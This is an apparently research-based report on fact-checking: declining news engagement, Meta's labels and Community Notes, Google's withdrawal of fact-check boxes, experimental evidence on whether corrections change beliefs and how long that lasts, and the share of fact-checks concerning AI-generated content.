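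The disengaged group is growing. In the 46 markets that the Reuters Institute can compare, the share of people who are very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026. Casual users, who typically see news about once a week and have little or no interest in it, rose from 16% to 25% of respondents. The share of people who sometimes or often avoid the news rose from 29% in 2017 to 42% in 2026. Trust in news also fell. Fact-checking sites draw mainly heavy news users, as Ray and colleagues found on Twitter. The institute's most engaged group, "news lovers", has shrunk from 29% to 22% of respondents since 2021.

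Training in how to use news might help a little. The 22% of people who had received some in 2025 used more ways of checking, including fact-checking sites. They also tended to be better educated, so it is unclear from the survey how much of the difference is due to training.

### Which explanations rest on self-report

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and people tend to overstate virtuous habits such as checking the news. Low figures are therefore more believable than high ones. When 91% of a young, educated sample say they have never used Full Fact, few are likely to be hiding a fact-checking habit. Figures such as the 25% who say they would go to a fact-checking site, or the 82% who ask for more fact-checking on television, are weaker evidence because those answers take no effort to give.

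Disengagement is the best-supported explanation, because behavioural records from Twitter and the 2016 browsing logs agree with the surveys. Low awareness is also well supported, though the detailed figures come from a single British sample.

The idea that people rarely feel doubt is harder to test. In the 2016 logs, people seldom went to Google after reading an untrustworthy site, but we can't tell from the logs whether they believed the story or doubted it and didn't bother to check. None of these researchers asked people what they were thinking when a claim appeared on their screens. The closest evidence is the focus groups' reaction to the nurses pledge, which involved 52 people and one claim.

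Graham and Porter's experiments did test motivation, and they support the view that people skip fact-checks because reading one doesn't seem worth the trouble. It is uncertain how much of that trouble is the time it takes, since the 22-person study timed a different task. Distrust is the weakest explanation for why most people don't consult fact-checks, although it may well explain why some refuse to.

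Tulin and colleagues measured actual choices, and their results suggest that many people will read a fact-check if someone offers it. Respondents requested an average of 3.9 of the ten fact-checks offered. The share requesting a fact-check ranged from 31% for a statement about a Ukrainian law on Russian-language news to 53% for one about Russian attacks on civilian targets. These rates are far higher than those in the browsing logs, but the war dominated the news that spring and the survey company was rewarding respondents for their time, which may have raised demand.

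## Do platforms bring fact-checks to the people who need them?

People accepted about four in ten of the fact-checks that Tulin and colleagues offered them. A social media company or search engine can offer fact-checks to hundreds of millions of people, and can put them beside the false claim, where even someone who believes it will come across them. The main ways of doing this have been Meta's fact-check labels, Google's fact-check results and Community Notes, which X developed and Meta has adapted. Since the start of 2025, Meta has stopped using fact-checkers' labels in the United States and Google has dropped its fact-check results.

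### Meta's labels

Meta's partners work from a dashboard that the company built for them in 2016. It lists posts, links, pictures and videos that Meta's software has flagged as likely misinformation, partly because users reported them. Fact-checkers can also bring in posts they have found themselves. When they finish an investigation, they rate the post. The ratings "False", "Altered" and "Partly false" have consequences, which Meta described in a report on its work in the European Union in the second half of 2025:

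- The post gets a notice that leads to more context. People who try to share it see a warning first, and people who have already shared it get a notification.
- The post appears lower in people's feeds. The drop is steep for "False" and "Altered" posts and smaller for "Partly false" ones.
- Pages, groups, profiles and websites that repeatedly share "False" or "Altered" content disappear from recommendations for a time, and cannot advertise or earn money.

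Meta's software then looks for identical and nearly identical posts and treats them the same way. This basic form of claim matching lets one fact-check cover many posts. Between July and December 2025, people in the EU viewed more than 17 million pieces of Facebook content labelled as false. About 120,000 articles by fact-checkers supported those labels, or roughly 140 labelled posts per article.

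These totals come from Meta, and counts for other periods are hard to reconcile. *The Great Retreat*, a white paper from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), gives about 25 million for the first half of 2025 in one chapter and about 35 million for a similar period in another.

Meta also reports how often people gave up on sharing a labelled post. In the second half of 2025, this ranged from 29% of attempts in Romania to 62% in Portugal. Meta gave no matching figure for unlabelled posts, so it is unclear how many of these people would have given up without the label. The figures also don't measure whether people stopped believing the claim.

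Once a false post is labeled, everyone who sees it also sees the correction. People who saw it earlier, who may be most of the audience of a fast-moving post, miss the correction unless they shared the post and get the notification. The EFCSN suggests showing widely shared false posts again, with the label, to the people who saw them the first time. Meta currently moves false posts down the feed instead, which hides the correction along with the claim.

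The labels also depend on a fact-checker reviewing the post. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, found in an earlier opinion that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues.

CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg says ending fact-checks will curb censorship. Fact-checkers say he's wrong* reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said ending the American fact-checking programme would greatly reduce censorship on Meta's platforms. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Meta had been censoring too much harmless content.

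Fact-checkers reject the charge. They had no power to remove posts, and a label only adds information. But their ratings led Meta to show some posts to fewer people and to penalise accounts that shared several of them, which an affected user could reasonably call a restriction on speech. Meta designed those penalties and could have dropped them while keeping the labels.

### Google's fact-check results

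Google's system helped people who were already searching. ClaimReview, the tag that fact-checkers attach to an article, let Google show the claim and the verdict in a box in its search results. A user could learn that a rumour was false without opening the article.

Google showed these boxes for about ten years. In June 2025 it announced on a blog for web developers that it would stop. According to the EFCSN's white paper, Google said the feature was "not commonly used in Search" and no longer added significant value for users. It published no figures and did not consult fact-checkers beforehand. The EFCSN notes that Google reported in 2024 that the boxes had served fact-checks more than 120 million times in the EU in six months.

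The EU has about 450 million people, so that comes to about one box for every four people in half a year, and people may not have read the boxes they were shown. Google's description may be fair for searches as a whole, since few of them concern a claim that has been fact-checked. But the boxes mattered to the people who did search for such a claim, and a third of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey said they would use a search engine to check a doubtful story.

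Fact-checks now appear in Google's results as ordinary links with a snippet of text that Google's software picks, and the snippet can be badly misleading. The organiser of a London rally called "Unite the Kingdom" claimed that three million people had attended, while police estimated 110,000 to 150,000. After Full Fact published a correction, Google's results showed a snippet from deep in the article that suggested a crowd of "over a million", a phrase that referred to an earlier event about the Iraq war.

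Full Fact searched Google for its own recent fact-checks and found that in 10–15% of cases the fragment shown suggested the opposite of the article's conclusion. Google replied that it uses such examples to improve its results. The old boxes might not have prevented these errors, since Google could have shown a misleading fragment alongside them, but they did put the verdict where people would see it.

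YouTube, Google Search, Microsoft's Bing and LinkedIn also withdrew from the fact-checking commitments in the EU's disinformation code in early 2025. The code was voluntary, but on 1 July 2025 it became what the European Commission calls a significant benchmark for compliance with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. TikTok kept its commitments, but its users rarely see the fact-checks because it mostly responds to them by removing videos rather than adding context.

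### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes works without a fact-checking organisation. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, any adult on Facebook, Instagram or Threads whose account is in good standing and more than six months old can apply to be a contributor. A contributor writes a note of up to 500 characters on a public post, with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it "helpful" or "not helpful". The note appears under the post only if contributors who have usually disagreed in the past rate it helpful.

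The system can place contributors relative to one another using their past ratings, without data on how they vote. In an explanation quoted by Social Media Today, X says that people who rate the same notes alike probably see things in similar ways, and people who rate them differently probably do not.

An invented example shows the effect. Eight contributors have already rated dozens of notes. Six of them nearly always agree with one another, and the other two nearly always take the opposite view. Two new notes come up, and each gets six "helpful" ratings out of eight:

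| | Helpful ratings from the six | Helpful ratings from the two | Total | Average of the two groups' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 50% |
| Note B | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 83% |

A majority vote would publish both notes. If the system gives each group equal weight and sets the bar at 75%, only note B appears.

The real algorithm gives each contributor a position on a scale instead of sorting people into two camps. It estimates how much of a note's support comes from the raters' positions and how much remains after allowing for those positions. Leaving aside an adjustment for people who rate everything generously, the expected rating is *h* + *v* × *s*, where *v* is the contributor's position, *s* is the note's slant towards one end of the scale, and *h* is its general helpfulness, the only part that counts towards publication. If the six are at *v*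 = 1 and the two at *v* = −1, note A has a slant of 0.5 and a general helpfulness of 0.5, while note B has a slant of −0.17 and a general helpfulness of 0.83.

This makes it hard for one side to take over the system by outnumbering the other, but it also means that an accurate note may never appear. Suppose note A corrects a false claim that the two dissenters believe. Their ratings keep the note hidden, however good its sources are. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calls this a veto for partisans.

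The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion published on 26 March 2026, warns that two large groups that disagree about nearly everything may share a prejudice against a minority. Their support for a misleading note about that minority would then look like agreement across viewpoints. The algorithm may also divide contributors by something other than politics. A technical expert told the Board that if contributors in some country were mostly divided over a football star, the algorithm would learn that division and look for agreement across it.

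Contributors can also try to manipulate which notes are shown. Research on X cited by the Board found that 5–20% of raters could strategically suppress helpful notes. On Meta's platforms, a published note can disappear during its first two weeks if later ratings go against it. Meta told the Board that it had not detected coordinated manipulation of this kind.

A community note on Meta's platforms differs from a fact-checker's label in several ways:

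| | Fact-checker's label | Community note |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A partner organisation | Contributors who usually disagree |
| Politicians' posts and opinions | Exempt | Eligible |
| Spread of the post | Reduced, if rated false, altered or partly false | Unaffected |
| Near-identical copies | Software labels them automatically | Get the note only if contributors agree |

### How many notes appear, and how late

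In September 2025, Meta said that contributors had written more than 15,000 notes, of which it had published about 6%, or roughly 900. According to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*, the number of published notes passed 2,000 by the end of that month. Similarly, on X, 8.3% of the notes that contributors proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 reached "helpful" status, and 87.7% stayed in "Needs More Ratings".

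A low share is not a failure in itself, because many proposed notes are poor or unnecessary and the Board accepts that a high bar protects quality. The number of good notes that stay hidden matters more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at misleading posts on X for which somebody had proposed an accurate note, and found that users never saw the note in 74% of cases.

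Meta's programme has grown since then. In September 2026 the company reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. Mündges, who argues from the fact-checkers' side, takes the 50,000 to be published notes and compares them with the 49 million labels Meta reported for the EU in 2025, or about one note per thousand labels.

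That comparison overstates the gap, because it sets individual notes against labelled posts, most of which are copies. It is fairer to compare notes with fact-checking articles. About 20,000 articles a month supported Facebook labels in the EU in late 2025, while Meta's American contributors have produced about 3,000 notes a month since the notes became public, a gap of about seven to one. The gap may be smaller still, since fact-checkers could have written some of those articles earlier.

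Mündges attributes the difference to copies, saying each one needs a new note. Meta's rules do allow some reuse. When its software finds a near-identical post in the same app, Meta asks contributors whether the existing note belongs there too. But this extra approval takes time, and pages that automatically post the same made-up story hundreds of times can add copies faster than notes are approved for them.

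Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day with notes as it did with fact-checks. For Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, journalists looked for notes on Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

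Both findings could be true if contributors annotate different posts from the ones fact-checkers choose. AFP's choices are not a random sample of falsehoods, and Meta pointed out that its system is younger than X's. Even so, 3% is very low for a programme that replaced professional fact-checking, and some research suggests that notes tend to cover easier subjects. In one study the Board received, about half of the notes were on "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes about charged political events often went unpublished.

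The notes that do appear tend to be late. Two studies of X put the average delay between a post and its published note at 26 hours and 65.7 hours. The effect of such delays depends on how fast posts spread. Suppose a post gets half of its eventual views in the first six hours, and half of the remainder in every six hours after that. By the 26th hour it has had 95% of its views, so a note that halved the views still to come would cut the total by about 2.5%. A note after 65.7 hours would make almost no difference.

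Real posts do not follow such a smooth curve, and some reach a new audience days later. Pilarski and Pröllochs, of the University of Giessen, cite field studies in which notes substantially reduced later reposting of misleading posts, whatever their political side. The Board cites other research, which found that notes might come too slowly to affect the early stage, when a post spreads most. Both findings can be true, since a note can still work well on the views that come after it. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) also mentions a study in which a note restrained people who had posted something misleading once, while repeat offenders posted more after a correction.

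During emergencies the system has sometimes hardly worked. Researchers followed five prominent X accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots in Britain, which began after the Southport stabbings. The accounts drew more than 430 million views. At the height of the riots they shared 1,060 posts, and only one got a Community Note, though not all of the posts were necessarily false.

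When a post gets a note, Meta notifies people who had already reposted it, commented on it or requested a note, but not those who only scrolled past. The 200 million people who saw a note in July are a far larger audience than any fact-checking site has. That figure does not show how many others saw the same posts before the notes appeared, or how many people clicked the banner, which users must do to see the whole note and its source.

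### What users want checked

Since June 2024, any user of X has been able to ask for a note on a post. These requests let researchers compare what people want checked with what contributors choose to check. Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026), in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, collected 558,190 notes that called a post misleading and an equal number of requests, from June 2024 to May 2025. They then compared the posts behind them:

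| Average for posts with | Requests | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 4.8 million | 2.2 million |
| Reposts | 5,284 | 2,646 |
| Followers of the author | 5.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Share in English | 76% | 56% |
| Share about politics and government | 58% | 51% |

People asked for notes on posts with about twice as many views as the posts that contributors wrote notes on. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a post that millions see has more people who might ask for a note. A few posts with very high view counts also pull up the averages. Pilarski and Pröllochs acknowledge that a widely seen post is not necessarily more harmful, so contributors who write notes on less-viewed posts in French or Spanish may be doing useful work that few people request.

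The researchers also tested whether users' requests for notes change what contributors do. X shows requests only to Top Writers, contributors with a record of notes that others found helpful, so they could compare people who could and could not see a request on the same post. Without a visible request, Top Writers were 27% less likely than others to write a note at any given moment. A visible request raised their rate of writing by 32% on average.

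A request that appeared 12 to 24 hours after the post doubled the Top Writers' rate, but one that appeared in the first six hours raised it by only 20%, an increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Contributors wrote their notes on the posts in this test an average of 11.4 hours after the post went up. By then, a post on the invented curve above has had almost three-quarters of its views, and each note still had to wait for ratings.

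X showed a request only if at least four people had asked for a note on the post and the post had at least one request for every 25,000 views. Only 6.7% of posts with any requests qualified. The most-viewed posts needed the most requests, and one with 4.8 million views would have needed about 190. X was still testing the feature at the time and has since adjusted the rules slightly.

### Should notes replace fact-checkers?

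Before its American test began, Meta said it expected notes to be less biased than fact-checking and to work at a larger scale, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta plans to test Community Notes using an algorithm from X*. The argument about bias has some merit because a fact-checking organisation can reach a verdict on its own, while a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Some research also finds that people trust notes more than fact-checkers' flags. Notes can also correct politicians, which Meta's fact-checking partners cannot do.

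But handing fact-checking to volunteers has not made it politically even. Pilarski and Pröllochs cite research in which X's contributors annotated Republicans' posts more often than Democrats'. Requests for notes showed the opposite pattern. Neither pattern proves bias, because a fair system would annotate Republicans' posts more often if they contained more misleading claims. A company that took fact-checkers' focus on the right as evidence of bias would have to conclude that the volunteer system is biased too.

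Community notes and professional fact-checking also depend on each other. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) found that notes cite fact-checking sources up to five times more often than earlier research reported. According to the EFCSN's white paper, one in 27 proposed notes on X links to a fact-checking organisation, and notes linking to the EFCSN's own members were twice as likely to win agreement. Meta pays for a good deal of fact-checkers' work, and contributors may have a harder time finding sources if fact-checkers lose that work.

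The white paper argues that notes in their present form do not work against disinformation. It cites a low publication rate and long delays. During the 2024 European Parliament election, it reports, fewer than 15% of the false posts that EFCSN members found on X had a visible note. The EFCSN speaks for organisations that Meta pays, so it has an interest in the outcome. It wants companies to combine notes with professional checks rather than abandon them. In a comment to the Oversight Board, it suggested a "fast lane" that might publish certified fact-checkers' notes automatically or give their ratings more weight.

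Meta had asked the Board only how to decide which countries to leave out when it introduced notes abroad, so in March 2026 the Board made no recommendation on whether Meta should keep paying fact-checkers. The Board also lacked the data to judge how well notes were working in the United States, and relied mostly on studies of X. It concluded that notes could help free expression if they appeared quickly enough, in large enough numbers, and with protection against manipulation. It advised Meta not to introduce them in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and at first to leave out repressive states and places with a history of large disinformation networks.

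On misinformation in general, the Board expressed "serious doubts" about how far notes could deal with false claims linked to harm, but it also saw an advantage in them because a note adds speech without restricting the post. Fact-checkers emphasised the doubts. Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* and the EFCSN (2026) both presented the opinion as finding notes alone inadequate, which is slightly firmer than the Board's wording.

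In June, Meta's *Community Notes PAO* recorded that the company was "implementing in part" the Board's main recommendation and promised to consider the Board's criteria and update the Board as it expanded. On 9 September, Meta started testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Mexico and Argentina. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that people there can sign up as contributors, but the public will see no notes during the test and fact-checking continues for now. Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region, is not included.

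Meta says it will start publishing notes in these countries and move away from fact-checking there once it is confident the notes work well, but it has set no date. Mündges objects that Meta has not defined success either, whether as a publication rate, a maximum delay or a share of viral falsehoods that must get a note. These countries include Venezuela and Nicaragua, whose governments have long records of repression. Since Meta is not yet publishing notes there, it has not formally gone against the Board's advice, but the contributors it signs up may already be at some risk if anyone can identify them.

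The Board then went further than it had in March and urged Meta to keep both fact-checking and Community Notes, according to the Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). LatamChequea (2025), a regional network of 48 fact-checking organisations in 21 countries, had already told the Board that it welcomed notes as a complement to professional fact-checking but not as a substitute.

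As of Meta's September update, only people in the United States could see its Community Notes, while fact-checkers' labels continued in the EU. Meta says in its *Report March 2026* (2026) that it is keeping its European practices under review in light of Community Notes. So readers in France can't see a note on an American publisher's false post, and according to Mündges, Meta discourages French fact-checkers from labelling the post because the publisher is outside their country.

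## Do fact-checks change the minds of those who see them?

Fact-checks do change minds on average, by a modest amount. Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, pooled 30 studies of political fact-checks with 20,963 participants. People who had seen a fact-check held more accurate beliefs than people who had not, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fact-check held a more accurate belief than about 61% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if fact-checks had no effect.

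The effect was weaker when a fact-check used a rating scale or refuted only part of a claim. Both are common, since PolitiFact rates every claim on a scale and many political claims are partly right, like Trump's claim about oil. Participants' existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also weakened the effect substantially.

Full Fact, Africa Check and Argentina's Chequeado ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom with two American political scientists, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood. Participants saw fact-checks on subjects such as COVID-19, climate change and the economy. According to Full Fact's *Fact checking works* (2021), the partners decided in advance to publish the findings whatever they were. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while the false claims on their own had raised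 it by less than 0.07.

Knight Foundation's *Facebook's responsibility* (2020) reports a similar result from a simulated Facebook feed. Corrections made people's beliefs 0.62 points more accurate on a five-point scale, while misinformation alone made them 0.13 points less accurate. A correction can raise accuracy by more than a single exposure to a false claim lowers it because some people already believed the claim, or something like it, before the experiment.

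Fact-checks seem to work best on people who have little stake in the subject. In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, fact-checks of French campaign rumours lowered belief much less among French participants than among Americans. Left-leaning French participants changed their beliefs more than right-leaning ones, and Macron voters more than Le Pen voters. The articles were not politically balanced, so this difference doesn't show that right-leaning people resist correction in general.

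Researchers once feared that fact-checks could strengthen false beliefs. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that correcting George W. Bush's false statements about weapons in Iraq made strong conservatives believe them more. This became known as the backfire effect, but later studies have mostly failed to find it.

### Labels and people who distrust fact-checkers

Platforms usually deliver a fact-check as a warning label, which is far shorter than an article. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw no labels, and others saw labels on a high proportion of the false posts. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), an article by a Spanish fact-checking organisation, gives their results:

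| | Fall in belief in false posts | Fall in willingness to share them |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| People with low trust in fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

Distrust roughly halved the effect on belief but did not remove it. The researchers offer two explanations, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine. People may accept a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry about looking foolish if they share something with a warning on it. The second explanation fits the table fairly well, because labels reduced sharing more than belief among distrustful people, but reduced belief more than sharing among participants as a whole.

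### How long a correction lasts

*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) tested 21 widely shared false claims during the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign. For each topic, the 17,681 participants saw nothing, the false claim alone, or the claim followed by PolitiFact's fact-check. They then rated the claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The claim alone raised belief by 4.3 points, and the fact-check lowered it by 10.5 points. People who saw both ended up about six points below those who had seen neither.

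The researchers surveyed participants again at least a week later, and about 66% of that six-point gap remained. Half remained at a third survey, more than two weeks after the first, though that figure covers only six claims.

In other experiments, the effect faded faster. Coppock and colleagues report that in Porter and Wood's multi-country study, 40% of the effect remained after two weeks, and the improvement was still detectable for 11 of 17 topics. The figure was 39% in the experiments behind *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*. In *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, Carey, Guess and colleagues found that gains in the United States and Britain disappeared within weeks, even when people saw fact-checks repeatedly.

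*Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) tested fact-checks of false claims about the 2024 Paris Olympics. Just before the Games, people in the United States, France and South Africa rated three false claims and saw a fact-check after each. Three weeks later they rated the same claims and three new false ones. On a scale from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate), the fact-checked claims averaged 3.86 and the new ones 3.79, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The correction lasted for only two of the six claims.

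This test is harder than it looks because participants had already seen the old claims, and repetition tends to make a claim more believable. A fact-check that only cancelled out this effect would appear useless in the comparison. The effect of confirming true statements lasted much better. Three weeks later, confirmed statements averaged 2.20, compared with 3.40 for new true statements.

Fact-checkers can slow the fading by how they write corrections. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports experiments in which belief drifted back after every kind of correction, but corrections lasted longest when they gave both the false detail and the true one. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, also advises that debunking works best when it explains in detail why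 the claim is wrong.

### Beliefs move more than attitudes

People can learn that a politician said something false and still like the politician just as much. Coppock and colleagues asked participants to rate how warmly they felt towards the people and groups in each claim on a 100-point scale. Fact-checks moved these ratings by less than a quarter of a point. In an earlier experiment by Nyhan and co-authors, Trump's supporters accepted a correction of one of his claims without thinking less of him. The ten-country vaccine experiments also found no change in attitudes to vaccines.

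There are exceptions, such as an experiment in which people judged a candidate's debate performance more favourably after a fact-check confirmed what the candidate had said. But a voter usually has many reasons for supporting someone, and a fact-check deals with one statement.

### What labels do to posts without them

A label on one false post can make unlabeled false posts more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *The Implied Truth Effect* and explained it with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. If fact-checkers label the false posts they find, a reader may take a missing label as a sign that a post has passed a fact-check.

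In a simplified version, suppose a reader gives a headline a probability *p* of being true. The reader also thinks that fact-checkers examine a share *c* of all headlines, label every false one they examine and never make mistakes. If the headline has no label, the reader should raise the probability to *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). A headline that starts at 50% rises to 80% if the reader thinks fact-checkers examine three-quarters of headlines, but only to 53% if the reader thinks they examine a tenth.

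In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the notice Facebook was then using, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". These participants rated 18.7% of the labelled headlines and 22.9% of the unlabelled false ones as accurate. Participants who saw no labels rated 22.0% of the false headlines as accurate.

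The second experiment used a bold red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people which stories they would consider sharing. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines:

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
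| True headlines with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% of participants thought unstamped headlines had passed a check. Adding "TRUE" stamps cut that to 16.0% and removed the implied truth effect, but it also made people less willing to share true stories that nobody had checked, and it would give fact-checkers more work.

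The harm grows as coverage falls because more false posts go unlabelled and benefit from it. In the second experiment, a stamp lowered sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and a missing stamp raised it by 6.4. If these effects stay the same at any level of coverage, stamping 75% of false headlines cuts their average sharing from 29.8% to about 21%, while stamping 10% raises it to about 34%. Stamping reduces sharing overall only if it covers more than about 32% of false headlines, or about 21% using the first experiment's smaller effects. Pennycook and colleagues put this threshold at roughly a third.

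But the effects may differ on Facebook. The researchers told participants in the second experiment that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. A Facebook user who knows that fact-checkers examine very few posts has little reason to trust an unlabelled one, as the 53% in the example shows. Labels are therefore most likely to do net harm where coverage is low and readers believe it is high. Delay makes this worse, since a false post has no label while it waits for a check.

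### Six months of fact-checks in South Africa

Most of these experiments showed people a few fact-checks and gave them little choice about reading them. To learn how months of fact-checks affect people in ordinary life, Bowles et al. (2022) worked with Africa Check to send fact-checks to South Africans on WhatsApp. *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary* is their registered plan to measure the effects after three months, after six months and about nine months after the messages stopped.

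The researchers recruited adults through Facebook advertisements between October 2020 and September 2021. The 8,947 people who enrolled were 28 years old on average and mostly lived in cities. A control group received no fact-checks. Everyone else got the same three every two weeks for six months, in one of four formats:

- a text message with a one-sentence summary of each fact-check and a link to the article
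- a short podcast of four to six minutes
- Africa Check's usual podcast of six to eight minutes, in which two presenters explain how they checked each claim
- the usual podcast with added passages acknowledging that fear and concern for family can lead anyone to believe a false story

Participants could ignore the fact-checks, so the researchers also tested whether money would encourage them to pay attention. Most of those who received fact-checks took monthly quizzes about them and earned more if they got most answers right. The rest, and the control group, took quizzes about popular culture.

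Financial incentives made a large difference to engagement. People quizzed on the fact-checks answered about half of the questions on recent ones correctly at the end, compared with 40% in the control group. People who received fact-checks but were quizzed on popular culture engaged much less. Those who received the text messages clicked only about 11% of the links, though the messages themselves gave the verdict. Interest continued after the payments ended, with about 89% of people quizzed on the fact-checks signing up for the podcast, compared with 75% of the control group.

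At the end of the study, 4,543 people completed a survey that included true and false stories Africa Check had not covered. The researchers measured discernment, or how much more a person believes true news than false news. Discernment rose by 0.06 standard deviations among people given fact-check quizzes, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Nearly all of the gain came from doubting false stories more. Belief in four well-known conspiracy theories fell by 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

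The text messages and the empathetic podcast produced most of the improvement in discernment, and people who received either also said they shared less from social media. The researchers had expected the podcasts to do better than plain text. The text messages may have done so well because a single sentence is easy to take in between other messages.

Participants also trusted social media less and knew more about how to verify a story, but they got their news from the same places as before and did not check stories more often. People who received the texts reported being 0.16 standard deviations more willing to follow COVID-19 rules. People who received fact-check quizzes viewed the government slightly more favourably; many of the fact-checks had refuted outlandish claims about politicians.

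The improvements are small and mostly self-reported. About half of those who enrolled dropped out, though at similar rates in every group. Participants had also volunteered for a study of misinformation, so a random sample of South Africans might have paid less attention.

### One million viewers

Suppose one million people watch a false video and a fact-checker later publishes a check of it. The calculation below uses round numbers, all of them illustrative, because nobody has measured every step for the same video:

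- **Belief:** 20% of viewers, or 200,000 people, believe the video. Participants in the first implied truth experiment rated 22% of false headlines as accurate when there were no labels.
- **Reach:** 3% of viewers later see the fact-check. This is close to the 2.7% in the 2016 browsing data.
- **Effect:** 25% of the believers who see the fact-check change their minds, close to the average effect of labels in Martel and Rand's experiments.
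- **Decay:** half of those who change their minds have gone back to their old belief after two weeks.

The fact-check then reaches 6,000 believers and changes the minds of 1,500, of whom 750 still hold the corrected belief two weeks later. The other rows change one number at a time:

| | Believers who see the fact-check | Minds changed | Still changed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 3% reach, 25% effect | 6,000 | 1,500 | 750 |
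| Effect doubled to 50% | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Effect raised to 100% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Reach raised to 30% | 60,000 | 15,000 | 7,500 |

Doubling a fact-check's reach would change as many minds as doubling its effect, but reach matters more because it has much more room to grow. At 3% reach, even a fact-check that convinced everyone who saw it would leave 194,000 of the 200,000 believers unconvinced. Raising the original fact-check's reach to 30%, without making it more persuasive, would change more than twice as many minds as that perfect one.

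A platform could reach 30% of viewers by labelling the video after 70% of its views, so that the remaining 300,000 viewers saw the warning with it. An article on a fact-checker's site would probably change fewer minds than the 1,500 in the starting row, because its readers are mostly heavy news users, who may be less likely to believe the video. If only 10% of them believed it, the fact-check would change 750 minds.

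## How much of what fact-checkers face is made with AI?

In recent counts, between 15% and 25% of published fact-checks dealt with synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that generative AI has produced or substantially altered. These percentages don't show how much synthetic content people make or how much false synthetic content reaches an audience. Both matter as much and are far harder to measure.

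A made-up example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose people in one country make a million AI videos in a month, mostly jokes and advertisements. Of these, 50,000 contain a false claim about real events, and 500 of the false ones reach more than 10,000 viewers each. Fact-checkers publish 200 articles that month, 30 of them about AI videos. AI then accounts for 15% of fact-checks, but fact-checkers have covered at most 6% of the false AI videos that reached more than 10,000 viewers. If people made another million videos that nobody watched, both percentages would stay the same.

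Nobody has a full count of what people make, but the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, has published a partial figure. According to its *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026), a pro-Russian network called Pravda was publishing 6,000 articles a month in Bulgarian before Bulgaria's election in April 2026. That figure covers all the articles, whether or not Pravda used AI to write them. In March 2026, 34 fact-checking organisations across Europe published a total of 1,690 fact-checks, on every subject and in all their languages.

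### EDMO's monthly count

EDMO has tracked AI in fact-checks since March 2023. Its coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, told the EESC, an EU advisory committee, that EDMO sends a questionnaire every month to its 55 member organisations, which cover all EU countries and Norway. Usually between 31 and 38 of them reply. They report how many fact-checks they published and how many concerned false content that somebody had created or altered with AI:

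| Month | All fact-checks | About AI-made content | Share | About everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% | 1,355 |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% | 1,512 |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | 1,353 |
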